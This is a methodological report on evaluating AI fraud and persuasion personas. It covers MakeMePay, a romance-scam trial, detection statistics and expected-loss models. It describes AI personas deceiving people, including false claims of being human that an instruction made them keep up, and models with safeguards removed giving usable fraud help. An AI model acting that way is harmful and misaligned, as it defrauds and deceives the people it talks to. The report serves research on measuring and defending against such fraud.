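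OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released with the model, describes a test called MakeMePay. One AI model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another model, GPT-4o, which has been told that it has just received $100 and should use it rationally. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each model playing the con artist. GPT-4.5 obtained a payment most often, in 57% of conversations, but deep research, OpenAI's research agent, took the most money, 21% of the total available.

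GPT-4.5 received payments more often than deep research but took less money overall. OpenAI found from the transcripts that this was because GPT-4.5 tended to ask for small sums, such as $2 or $3. GPT-4.5 took less than 21% of the money, or $21 per conversation, so its average payment must have been under $37 in the conversations where GPT-4o paid. Deep research took $21 per conversation from fewer payments, so its average must have been above $37. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on whether one measures how often it was paid or how much it took.

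MakeMePay is cheap to run and no one loses money in it, but its target is GPT-4o, which has no living expenses and can't phone a relative for advice. Its training to be helpful may also make it unusually willing to give when asked politely. The test can compare con artists under identical conditions, but their ranking might differ with human targets. OpenAI wrote in the same report that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion in the real world.

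A companion test, MakeMeSay, counts the target's action only if the target doesn't detect the manipulation. The manipulator must get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword, and loses if GPT-4o can name the codeword afterwards. GPT-4.5 won 72% of these games. Deep research, which took the most money in the payment test, won only 24% when it also had to avoid detection.

The best recent evidence on payments by people comes from charity fundraising. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants chatted by text with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers. They could then give any part of a £1 study bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6p. The share of participants who donated was 6 percentage points higher with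 the AI than with the fundraisers, and donors gave an average of 12.9p more.

The money was real, but the stakes were low. Participants had received it minutes earlier, could lose at most £1 and gave it to a genuine charity. People would be more reluctant to give a stranger £5,000 of their savings, but the study can't show how much more. The AI also didn't have to keep up a false identity.

Keeping up a human persona might have made the AI less persuasive. In a related experiment on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at the speed of a human debater, instead of sending nearly 300 words almost at once. People rated the slower version 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale, but it changed their opinions by 4.2 points less. A persona designed to win a humanness test could therefore be less persuasive than an undisguised AI. Whether it would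 also collect less money is uncertain, because what changes people's opinions may not be what gets them to act, as in the petition experiments.

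## One trial that measured trust, suspicion and compliance together

In their seven-day romance-scam trial, Gressel and colleagues recorded how much people trusted an AI persona, whether they doubted it and whether they did what it asked. Every participant also texted a real person during the same week, for comparison. Few studies collect all of this from the same people. But only 22 people finished, and the best-known result, that the AI obtained more compliance than the humans, is less certain than it looks.

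### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited volunteers through the first author's university and connected networks. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 completed the week. They came from 12 countries, and most had a degree. The researchers told them the study was about how people form relationships online and that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp, by text only, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. In fact, one partner was a trained member of the university's staff and the other was an AI. The researchers did not reveal this until the week was over, so the participants were targets of the deception rather than judges asked to spot an AI.

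Both partners followed a seven-day plan that drew on scammers' playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic. They began with small talk and moved to more personal subjects. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

The AI partner ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o summarising earlier chats. Other software imitated casual texting habits and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. The AI played either a software engineer from Mumbai or a social media consultant from Delhi, and had instructions never to reveal that it was an AI.

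After the week, participants rated their trust in each partner. The researchers then told them that one partner had been an AI, asked which one they thought it was, and then told them the answer.

### Trust and messages

Participants rated each partner on several trust scales, and the AI's average was higher on all of them.

| Scale | What it covers | p-value | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
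| Emotional trust | Confiding in the partner | 0.004 | 0.70 |
| Connection | Feeling positive, connected and less lonely | 0.020 | 0.54 |
| Reliableness | Expecting the partner to keep promises and plans | 0.076 | 0.40 |
| Virtual trust | Trusting the partner online and sharing personal details | 0.085 | 0.39 |
| Overall | Average of the scales | 0.007 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if people trusted both kinds of partner equally on average. The standardised difference is the average gap between a participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. The paper labels it *r*, which usually means a correlation, but the p-values are consistent with a standardised difference for 22 people. If the gaps followed a bell curve, an overall difference of 0.64 would mean about three in four participants trusted the AI more.

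The AI's lead was clearest on questions about feelings and weaker on whether the partner would keep a promise, which is arguably closer to what a fraud victim relies on when handing over money. None of the questions was about whether the partner seemed human. Participants also answered them after the app request, so agreeing or refusing may have affected their ratings.

Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. Gressel and colleagues describe this as nearly twice as many as the human partner received, but those shares amount to between 2.3 and 4 times as many. Participants enjoyed the AI's company, and one called it "almost addictive". But the count also depends on how the partners behaved. The AI sent its replies in short bursts and followed up after long silences, which gave participants more messages to answer.

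### Doubts during the week

Some participants briefly wondered whether the AI partner was human, usually because it seemed to know so much. Gressel and colleagues report that nearly all of these participants decided it was human, but they don't report how many people doubted the AI partner or how many doubted the human one. The trial therefore provides neither a detection rate for the week itself nor a false-alarm rate.

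The AI made some serious mistakes. It forgot a participant's name and introduced itself a second time, but participants readily accepted excuses such as being forgetful that day. After learning the truth, one participant described having asked the persona whether he was using AI to write his answers. The persona replied that he was typing between work projects, which convinced the participant that he was a real software developer. This false explanation calmed the participant much as true reassurance had calmed many of the Indian helpline's suspicious clients.

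More direct questions would probably not have helped. In a separate test, the researchers gave the persona's instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, then put five direct questions or challenges to each model, repeating each one 20 times. None of the 300 answers included an admission of being an AI.

The survey could have measured suspicion better, as it did not ask about it before the disclosure. Afterwards, participants said how surprised they were and how convinced they had been that the AI partner was human, but the paper does not report their answers. The enrolment form may also have affected suspicion by bringing AI to mind, since it asked which AI assistants people used.

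### Why 20 of 22 picked the right partner

When asked which partner had been the AI, 20 of the 22 participants answered correctly (91%, with a 95% interval from 72% to 97%). If everyone had guessed, a result at least this good would occur about once in 16,500 trials. The correction for lucky guesses described earlier suggests that about 18 people recognised the AI and the other four guessed.

This would be a 9% win rate in a side-by-side test. Even ELIZA reached 23% with Jones and Bergen's judges, though the comparison is rough because those judges had five minutes and these participants had a week of messages to think back on. Still, just before they had to choose, participants had trusted the persona more than the human partners.

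Gressel and colleagues call this apparently paradoxical and suggest hindsight bias as the most plausible explanation. On their account, once participants knew an AI had been present, they reinterpreted oddities they had overlooked or explained away.

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) defines the bias as believing that an event is more predictable after it becomes known than it was before, which makes people feel that they "knew it all along". *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) describes classic experiments in which people who were given a report of an event's outcome judged that outcome more likely, whether or not the report was true.

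The order of the questions is also a problem for this explanation. When participants chose, they knew that one partner had been an AI but not which one, so someone looking back for signs of a machine could have found them in the human's messages too. Without real differences between the two partners, participants would have been more confident but right only about half the time.

Roese and Vohs distinguish hindsight bias from learning. It is reasonable to use new information to make a judgement now, but hindsight bias is the mistake of thinking one could have made the same judgement earlier. Participants were making a current judgement when they worked out which partner was the AI, but hindsight bias could still have affected what they said about any doubts during the week.

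A simpler explanation is that the conversations contained cues people could perceive, but nothing had prompted them to use them. This fits Levine's truth-default theory. It would also explain how someone could trust a partner all week and then identify it as an AI minutes after learning that there was one.

However, the debriefing message described the AI as "designed to build trust" and mentioned romance scams. Participants could have picked the warmer and more attentive partner from that description alone, without noticing any signs of a machine. The 20 of 22 result may therefore overstate how artificial the AI seemed, and a neutral announcement would have been a better test. Participants also explained their choices in writing, but the paper does not report what they wrote.

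Researchers could measure hindsight bias by dividing participants at random before the disclosure. One half would say how likely each partner was to be an AI. The other half would learn which partner was the AI, then say what they would have answered without knowing. If the second half gave the AI partner a higher probability than the first half did, the difference would be hindsight bias.

### Did the AI really obtain more compliance?

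The AI persuaded 46% of participants to install its app, compared with 18% for the human partners. These percentages are closest to 10 and 4 of the 22 participants, although 10 of 22 would normally round to 45%. The 95% intervals are wide, from 27% to 65% for the AI and from 7% to 39% for the humans.

Gressel and colleagues call the AI's compliance rate significantly higher, but neither the December 2025 preprint nor the version published at USENIX Security in August 2026 gives a test or p-value for this result. Both versions also omit the number of participants who installed both apps, which is needed for a proper test. Other researchers can't work out this number from the released data, which Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) limit to a separate experiment on content filters, citing ethical constraints in *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix*.

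Every participant received requests from both partners, and people vary widely in how readily they agree to install something. A paired test takes this into account. Fisher's exact test, the standard choice for such small numbers, would be suitable if the partners had approached separate groups of 22 people. It gives p = 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

The usual test, McNemar's, uses only the people who installed one app and not the other, because those who installed both or neither don't show which partner was more persuasive. If the partners were equally persuasive, each person counted would be as likely to install the AI's app as the human's. The test calculates how surprising the actual split would be if that were true.

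With totals of 10 and 4, there are only five possibilities:

| Installed both apps | Only the AI's app | Only the human's app | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.070 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.109 | 0.065 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.146 | 0.092 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.180 | 0.118 |

By the exact test, the AI's lead is significant only if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the exact test because it is too cautious and misses real differences. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. By that test, the AI's lead is significant if at least three of the four complied with both. Exactly three would give a 7-to-1 split, the same as in one of the paper's examples, a study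 of 21 children before and after a transplant, where the exact p is 0.070 and the mid-p is 0.039.

Nobody outside the research team can tell which row is correct. If complying with one partner were independent of complying with the other, an overlap of three or more would occur about 23% of the time, and an overlap of four about 3%. The real chances are probably higher, since an obliging person is likely to install both apps.

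The published figures do not show that the difference is significant, but the AI's lead may well be real. The estimated gap is 27 percentage points whatever the overlap, and the AI also did better on the trust ratings. If the true gap is that large, a repeat of the trial would need roughly 25 to 65 participants, depending on the overlap, to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

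Ten of the 22 participants installed the AI's app and 20 identified the AI after the disclosure, so at least 8 did both. Whatever allowed these people to recognise the AI had not stopped them from complying with its request. This result doesn't depend on any comparison with the human partners.

The paper gives only group totals, so readers can't tell whether the people who trusted the AI most were more likely to install its app, or whether those with doubts were more likely to refuse. The trial collected the data needed to examine both questions, though data from 22 people would allow only rough answers.

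### How the trial's conditions affected the result

The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers, who have months of practice, would probably do better. The 18% therefore probably underestimates what criminals achieve and makes the AI's lead over them look too large, but this doesn't affect the AI's own 46%.

The required daily contact probably raised both compliance rates, because real targets can stop replying long before a scammer asks for anything. Its effect on the gap between them is harder to predict, because participants who were free to stop might have abandoned the less engaging human first or dropped the AI as soon as they had doubts. Ten people withdrew, which the researchers attribute to a lack of time or interest. If none of them would have installed either app, the rates among everyone who enrolled would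 be 31% for the AI and 13% for the humans.

Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger, so the 46% is almost certainly much higher than the share who would have paid. Gressel and colleagues say that it should not be read as a prediction of financial loss. The setting probably raised the figure further, because both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team and their requests seemed to have a university's backing. But according to the preprint, the AI sent its app as a shortened link, although the study's rules told participants not to send or request links, and this may have put off cautious people.

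The researchers argue that their participants were probably better with technology than typical scam victims, so more vulnerable people may be in greater danger. That is reasonable as far as technical knowledge goes, but people who volunteer to spend a week talking to strangers may also be more trusting than average, which would raise the rates. The short duration could also have affected the results in either direction, since longer contact can build trust or expose a persona.

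The partners also recommended different apps, each with a different pretext. The AI recommended a productivity app, and the human partners recommended a puzzle app. The AI persona had mentioned on day 5 that it was helping a friend improve the app, so by day 7 installing it was a favour to someone the participant had already heard about. Participants who disliked puzzles had a reason to refuse the human partner that was unrelated to trust. These differences probably helped the AI, though some people would rather have a game than a productivity tool. No statistical test can separate the effect of the partner from the effect of the app. The researchers could have avoided this problem without recruiting more participants by randomly deciding which partner recommended which app and using the same pretext for both.

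## Ceiling and floor effects

A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so close to the top of a measure that real differences between personas no longer show. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom. If 98% of targets click a link for one persona and 99% for another, the second may be much more convincing, but clicking was too small a request to reveal the difference.

### Three causes

A judge who gives one persona 5 out of 5 for humanness and then finds the next one even more human has to give it 5 as well. A scale with more levels might separate them.

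In other cases the task is too easy or too hard. Almost everyone answers a friendly greeting and almost nobody sends their savings to a stranger. A finer scale wouldn't help because people's behaviour barely varies, so researchers have to change the request.

Events can also be too rare for the sample size. If one target in 100 pays, there is about an 80% chance that nobody in a study of 22 people will pay. Researchers could still use the request to distinguish between two personas, but they would need far more people.

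Medical researchers have a rule of thumb that a questionnaire scale has a ceiling or floor effect if more than 15% of people get the highest or lowest possible score. *A Thai version of the Michigan hand questionnaire (Thai MHQ)* applies this rule. It suits ratings but not yes-or-no actions, because everybody then gets either the highest or the lowest score.

### What a ceiling does to an average

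Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, simulated studies that measure the same people twice. They gave the second set of scores a higher true average, then capped both sets at the same maximum. The usual comparison of averages understated the true difference by about 15% when 10% of the first scores were at the cap, about 28% when 20% were, and about 39% when 30% were.

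A ceiling can also make equal averages look different. Wang and Li repeated the simulation with equal true averages but made the second set of scores vary 1.5 times as much. The cap then lowered the second set's average more, because more of its scores would have been far above the maximum. With 100 people and 10% of first scores at the cap, the usual test found a statistically significant difference 18% of the time instead of 5%.

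If impressions of real people vary more than impressions of one model, as suggested earlier, a ceiling would lower the real people's average rating more. The persona could then appear more human than real people when the two are equal.

Wang and Li correct for the ceiling with a Tobit model, which treats a top score as "at least this high", much as survival analysis treats a target who is still unsuspecting when the study ends. They tested it on data from 96 people who recalled lists of 12 words, with a third or more getting full marks each time. The estimated improvement was 0.18 words (p = 0.094) with the ordinary comparison and 0.38 (p = 0.045) with the Tobit model. The correction assumes that scores would follow a bell curve if there were no cap, which nobody can check above the cap.

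### Where the top is for verdicts and win rates

A pass rate can reach 100% in principle, but the score real people get is a more useful upper reference. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 test, people scored 67% and GPT-4 scored 54%, a gap of 13 points. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human score depends on what judges think AI can do. When AI is poor, people are easy to recognise, but as judges come to expect more of it, they mistake more people for machines. This lowers the human score, so a persona could catch up with it without improving.

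Judges who lean towards answering "human" can also raise pass rates close to the ceiling. Suppose that sensitivity (d′) is 0.5 in two studies. If judges in the first study call 67% of real people human, they will call about 48% of the AI partners human, a gap of 19 points. If judges in the second call 95% of real people human, they will call about 87% of the AI partners human, a gap of only 8 points. Both groups are equally good at telling people from machines, but the higher pass rate and smaller gap make the second persona look much closer to human.

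In a side-by-side test, the effective ceiling is a 50% win rate, where judges can't tell the persona from a person. Scores above that, such as GPT-4.5's 73%, reflect what judges expect humans to be like, so a higher win rate no longer means a closer imitation.

A result near 50% can also come from too few games. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test in Finland in which judges gave 17 correct final verdicts, 16 incorrect and 3 "undecided". The model passed by the criterion the researchers set in advance. But the 95% interval for 17 correct out of 33 definite verdicts runs from 35% to 68%, so judges might be right two-thirds of the time.

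### Ratings and times

Ratings bunch near the top when most people are satisfied with what they see or hear. In the invented ratings used earlier to explain d′, 30% of the real people received the maximum rating of 5, twice the share the rule of thumb allows. Confidence ratings can have the same problem. In the all-human round of the Personal Imitation Game, Wellyanto and colleagues asked players how sure they were on a scale from 0 to 100, and 5 of the 17 who identified the right person chose 100.

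Ratings don't always bunch at the ends of a scale. Figueiredo and colleagues report that after the ViKing phone calls, only 6% of participants called the voice "indistinguishable from a human" and 9% called it completely artificial, so a better voice could still have scored higher.

Times to suspicion tend to cluster at either end of the scale. On the video calls, 80.5% of participants chose the shortest option, less than 10 seconds, so Barrington and colleagues couldn't distinguish an agent detected after one second from one detected after nine. The ViKing participants' answers were similarly uneven, with only 8% saying they had first suspected an AI midway through the call and 6% towards the end.

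At the other extreme, a study may end before most targets suspect anything. Survival analysis correctly handles targets who hadn't become suspicious by the end, but it can't show which of two personas would have avoided suspicion for longer. If 90% of targets still trust both personas after a week, nearly all the information about how the personas differ would have come from later weeks, after the study ended.

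### Rare payments and large samples

Compliance falls quickly when targets must do more or comply repeatedly. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), researchers sent employees three simulated phishing emails. In one group, 143 people fell for at least one. Of these, 31.5% clicked in at least two emails and 5.6% in all three. For the "dangerous action", a step beyond clicking, the figures were 13.3% and 0.7%. The last figure represents a single person, so any comparison based on it would depend on one employee's behaviour.

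Easy requests leave too little room for higher scores. With the mildest warning, 18 of ViKing's 20 targets gave away the chief executive's phone number, so even a perfect caller could have persuaded only two more.

A count of zero needs particular care. Suppose that none of 22 people detects a persona, in a trial the size of the romance-scam one. (In the actual trial, some participants did have brief doubts.) Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the highest true rate that is still compatible with seeing no events among *n* people:

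upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 22 people detects the persona, the 95% upper limit on the true detection rate is 12.7%. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no detections would be below 5%. The same limit applies to payments, so a trial in which none of 22 people pays can't rule out a persona that defrauds one person in eight. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 people with no payments.

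*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, adds that researchers who find no events should ask how thoroughly and for how long they looked. If researchers searched transcripts only for "are you a bot?", the 12.7% is an upper limit only on the share of people who would have voiced a doubt.

Comparing two personas takes even more people. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number needed in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates and p̄ is their average:

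n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two constants correspond to a two-sided 5% significance test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| True rates | Gap in points | Ratio | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 1 | 2.00 | 2,319 |
| 5% and 10% | 5 | 2.00 | 435 |
| 20% and 40% | 20 | 2.00 | 82 |
| 40% and 50% | 10 | 1.25 | 388 |
| 98% and 99% | 1 | 1.01 | 2,319 |

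Near the floor, a difference that is small in percentage points can be large as a ratio. If the share of people who pay a fraudster rises from 1% to 2%, the number of victims doubles, which means 1,000 more victims for every 100,000 people contacted. A rise from 40% to 50% adds ten points but only a quarter more victims. Near the ceiling, a rise from 98% to 99% is small by either measure, though it halves the number of people who refuse.

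An increase in the share of people who comply from 1% to 2% may reflect about the same improvement in the persona as an increase from 40% to 50%. If people's willingness to comply follows a bell curve, the first increase takes a shift of 0.27 standard deviations and the second takes 0.25. But researchers need about six times as many people to detect the increase near the floor.

Few conversation studies are that large. *SoK* (2022), a review of phishing research, notes that simulated attacks need more participants so that enough of them fall for the attack to analyse. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) achieved this with 14,733 employees of one company, divided among 12 combinations of warnings, training and feedback. Each combination had about 1,225 people, which would give only about an even chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 2%. But half of the employees were eligible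 for training and half were not, so that comparison could include more than 7,000 people in each group.

### When the model refuses

An AI model that declines to play the persona gets no replies, clicks or payments. Its score of zero results from its safeguards and doesn't measure how well it could deceive people if someone got around them.

Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, measured how often models assist with fraud. They gave 14 models sequences of 12 requests about romance scams, identity theft and impersonating chief executives. Another model graded the responses from 1 to 6 for how directly a criminal could use them.

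Of these responses, 88.5% scored 1 (a refusal or no response) or 2 (generic information), so this figure is not a refusal rate. Only 5.6% scored 4 or more, meaning the material was at least ready to use. For two models modified to remove their safeguards, 22.5% of responses scored 4 or more.

Scores this low can't be used to rank the models by ability. When the requests sounded innocent, the highest predicted average was 3.26, for an unrestricted version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The lowest was 1.45, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model. Mai and colleagues found no clear tendency for larger or newer models to score higher.

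The study describes the scarcity of 5s and 6s as a ceiling effect, because those levels required models to carry out tasks largely on their own. By this report's definition it is a floor effect, since the responses cluster at the bottom of the scale. The study used only simple methods of getting around safeguards, and it graded the help models gave a criminal rather than their performance as a persona.

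Refusals depend heavily on the prompt. In the romance-scam study, Gressel and colleagues found that one sentence telling the model not to reveal that it was an AI overrode its training to disclose this.

Evaluators should therefore report separately how often a model plays the persona and how well it does so. Suppose model A accepts the role in 10% of conversations and obtains payment in half of those, while model B always accepts and obtains payment in 5%. Both obtain payment in 5% of all conversations, which is a fair comparison of the models as released. But a criminal who overcame A's refusals might have a persona ten times as effective as B's. This estimate is uncertain because the conversations in which A accepts the role may be unusual.

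### Old tests and new models

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level observed. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined, 29 met this definition, and older ones were more likely to be saturated. They use "stagnation" for scores that are indistinguishable but not near the top, which can result from noise or an insensitive test.

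Akhtar and colleagues point out that a benchmark isn't necessarily saturated when models reach the human level, because they may still differ above it. This is true of exams, where a higher mark is always better. But in the side-by-side Turing test, GPT-4.5's 73% and LLaMa's 56% are both above 50%, so the difference between them, though statistically significant, doesn't show which model imitates a person more closely.

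Tests that models passed in 2025 can hardly rank the stronger models of late 2026. If two new models both imitate people almost perfectly, with true win rates of 50% and 52%, reliably separating them would take about 9,800 games with each model. Jones and Bergen analysed only 1,023 games across all their systems.

Newer research often relies on older models. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI judges can tell people from machines, uses 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment. The pairs are useful for comparing judges, but the personas in them come from ELIZA, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa. Wellyanto and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since retired, so nobody can rerun their system.

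One response is to set a harder task, such as imitating a particular person to their friends. Wellyanto and colleagues propose this because it leaves more room for failure than imitating people in general. But it measures belief about identity as well as humanness, and it is difficult to do on a large scale. Their system drew on an archive of 434,085 messages, and the number of judges is limited by how many close friends the person has.

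Another option is to change the channel, for example to speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken conversation, people classified 72.8% of dialogues correctly, so the systems still had room to improve. AI judges would make such tests cheaper to run, but the nine that the researchers tried averaged only 45% accuracy.

### Remedies and their costs

Graded requests spread people out along the scale. A persona might ask for a reply, then a click, then £1, then £10, and researchers would record how far each target goes. But each request can affect the next. Someone who has given £1 may find it easier to give £10, or may decide that they have given enough. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning each target just one of the requests, but then they need more people.

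Longer contact helps when most targets are still unsuspecting at the end, but more people will drop out. Ten of the 32 people in the romance-scam trial withdrew within a week. At that rate, researchers who need 388 people per group would have to enrol 565 per group, and even that is enough only if the people who leave resemble those who stay. Longer contact also raises an ethical concern because participants may become attached to a persona. Gressel and colleagues stopped at seven days partly to limit that risk.

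Finer timing takes little extra work when researchers have recordings or time-stamped messages. Asking repeatedly gives more detail but can make targets suspicious. This is less of a problem with judges, who are already suspicious. In the Finnish test, judges gave 178 verdicts over 36 games. Of these, 24% were "undecided", compared with 8% of the final verdicts. A single forced choice at the end would not have recorded the judges' earlier doubt.

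Collecting many verdicts from each person can partly make up for a small sample. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, 22 listeners each judged 16 voice clips, giving 352 verdicts. These contain less information than verdicts from 352 people would, because some listeners are consistently better than others. If the correlation between one listener's verdicts were 0.1, the 352 would be equivalent to about 141 independent verdicts. Target actions are harder to repeat, since a person who has discovered one false persona will be wary of the next.

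A paired design, in which each person meets both personas, usually needs fewer people. To tell 40% from 50%, two separate groups would need 776 people in total. If only 20% of people respond differently to the two personas, a paired study would need about 155. Pairing helps less near the floor. Even if everyone who paid the weaker persona also paid the stronger one, telling 1% from 2% would still need nearly 800 people. Suspicion of one persona can also spread to the other, and a target who has paid once may have less money left.

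A human comparison arm shows where the useful top of the scale is. It can double the cost of a study, and researchers have to repeat it as people's expectations of AI change.

Publishing counts takes almost no effort. Jones and Bergen list wins and losses for every system in both groups of judges, so anyone can calculate an interval or combine their results with later ones. If ten comparable trials each reported no payments among 22 people, the upper limit on the payment rate would fall from 12.7% for one trial to 1.4% for all ten combined. Nobody could calculate this from ten reports of "0%" that omitted the number of people.

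## Which measures predict real harm

People who cite a humanness score as evidence about fraud rely on an argument that they seldom spell out. It has three premises:

1. A persona must pass as human to do harm.
2. Targets who do not suspect the persona will do what it asks.
3. Compliance in a test tracks losses outside it.

Each of the three premises fits some frauds, but none can be assumed to fit all of them. If all three were true, the persona that fooled the most judges would also cost its targets the most money.

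### Must a persona pass as human?

A romance scam would probably fail if the supposed lover admitted to being a chatbot, but other frauds may work without pretending to be human. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, studied people who knew they were talking to a chatbot but didn't know that it might be trying to extract their personal details.

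The researchers randomly assigned 502 people to 12 chatbots, one for each combination of three language models and four sets of instructions. The benign version just chatted. The direct version kept asking for personal information, while the user-benefits version answered the person's question before asking for anything. The reciprocal version also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

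More than 90% of the people who talked to one of the three malicious versions of the chatbot disclosed personal data. When a form asked for the same kind of information in return for a more personalised chat, 24% of people disclosed anything. Persistence may explain part of the gap, because a chatbot, unlike a form, can keep asking.

People mostly disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health or income. These details are much less dangerous to reveal than a bank password, and a paid study may have seemed a safe place to share them. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can collect personal information without pretending to be human, but it doesn't show that a chatbot could get people to hand over their savings. The ViKing phone calls also suggest that people will disclose information without being convinced they are talking to a human, since many who gave away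 the secret said afterwards that they had suspected a machine early on.

The direct and user-benefits versions collected the most data, but participants rated them as riskier than the reciprocal version and more often admitted to giving them false answers. Zhan and colleagues checked a sample of participants' admissions and denials against the details they had given the recruitment site. They could verify 61, and 57 of those were accurate. Of the 40 people with confirmed false answers, 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefits version, 4 to a reciprocal one and 3 to a benign one. The software that counted disclosures also counted false details, so the versions might rank differently if only true information were counted.

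### Does an unsuspecting target comply?

A target can believe everything a persona says about itself and still refuse its request. For example, a secretary who is sure that "Sophia" works in IT may refuse to tell her a password because the company forbids it. In the ViKing study, the share of people who disclosed the secret fell from 77% with the mildest warning to 33% with the strictest. The warnings didn't mention AI, so they would also have helped against a human caller. We can't tell from the study how often people believed the persona and still refused, because most participants said they had suspected an AI.

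Fraud victims often do not suspect anything, which can make the second premise look stronger than it is. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes Operation Level Up, a programme that finds victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud and warns them. Of the 3,780 people it notified in 2025, 78% did not know they were victims of a scam.

The 78% is the share of victims who were unsuspecting, whereas the premise is about the share of unsuspecting people who become victims. These can be very different. In the invented campaign described earlier, all 10 people who paid were unsuspecting when the persona asked for money, but they were only 10 of the 120 unsuspecting people. The 78% also describes a belief about honesty. Victims may have thought that they were dealing with a real investment adviser, but the figure doesn't show whether any of them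 had wondered if they were talking to a machine.

### From a free app to someone's savings

In the romance-scam trial, compliance was 46% with the AI and 18% with the humans. Complying meant installing a free app, and ViKing's targets gave away invented secrets, so neither group lost anything. By contrast, Operation Level Up stopped one man from cashing in $750,000 of retirement savings and one woman from selling her house to invest $500,000.

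A request for savings is larger than a request to install an app, and also harder to carry out. The target must have the money, and may need to visit a bank, apply for a loan or explain the payment to a spouse. Each step gives the target time to reconsider and someone else a chance to intervene. Hardly anyone would sell a house just to be polite, though many people would install an app for that reason.

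A test that exaggerated every persona's success by the same factor could still be useful, because it would rank the personas correctly. But the ranking may also depend on what is measured. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, the model that was paid most often didn't receive the most money. A persona that is good at getting people to agree to small favours may be bad at overcoming objections to a large payment.

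However, small requests are part of how real frauds work. Gressel and colleagues report that romance scammers introduce victims to a fake investment platform, show them early gains and often let them withdraw real money before pressing for larger sums. Installing an app reasonably imitates the first step. A better test would also measure how many people who take that step go on to later, more expensive ones.

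A completed payment does not always become a loss, because a bank can sometimes freeze the money after the target has believed the persona and done everything it asked. An FBI team asks banks to freeze fraudulent transfers when victims report them quickly enough. In 2025 it acted on 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%. The team acted only on cases that reached it with enough detail, so the 58% is not a reliable estimate for fraud in general.

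### A formula for expected losses

The links in the chain from first contact to loss can be written as a product:

expected loss = contacts × reply rate × share unsuspecting at the request × compliance rate × average amount

The compliance rate here is the share of unsuspecting targets who pay, and the average amount is the total that each payer loses. Suppose that two invented personas each receive 200 replies:

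| | Persona A | Persona B |
|---|---|---|
| Repliers who become suspicious | 10% (20) | 60% (120) |
| Still unsuspecting at the request | 180 | 80 |
| Unsuspecting targets who pay | 5% (9) | 20% (16) |
| Average payment | $500 | $1,000 |
| Total loss | $4,500 | $16,000 |

B does more than three times as much damage as A. Its disguise is weaker, but its compliance rate is four times as high and its payments are twice as large. An evaluator who measured only detection would call A more dangerous. Even if nobody suspected A, and the extra targets paid at the same rate, its total would rise only to $5,000.

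The comparison can change again if one persona has to contact many more people to get its 200 replies. If A contacted 1,000 people and B contacted 10,000, A would take $4.50 per person contacted and B $1.60. Loss per person contacted matters most to a fraudster with a limited list of phone numbers, while loss per conversation matters more to one with unlimited numbers but few staff.

The formula leaves out people who suspect the persona and pay anyway. If 2% of B's 120 suspicious targets paid $1,000 each, they would add $2,400 to the expected loss. Researchers can include them by calculating the loss separately for suspicious and unsuspecting targets and adding the two.

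It is also risky to assume that changing one factor leaves the others the same. Suppose a better disguise keeps all of B's 120 doubters from becoming suspicious, but they are cautious and only 1% of them pay. The share of unsuspecting targets rises from 40% to 100%, but the compliance rate falls from 20% to 8.6%, so the expected loss rises only from $16,000 to $17,200.

### Why a fraudster may want sceptics to leave

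Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, uses this difference between cautious and trusting people to explain why fraudsters email stories about West African riches that most readers find comical. He argues that the absurdity helps the fraudsters because it drives away people who would have replied but never paid.

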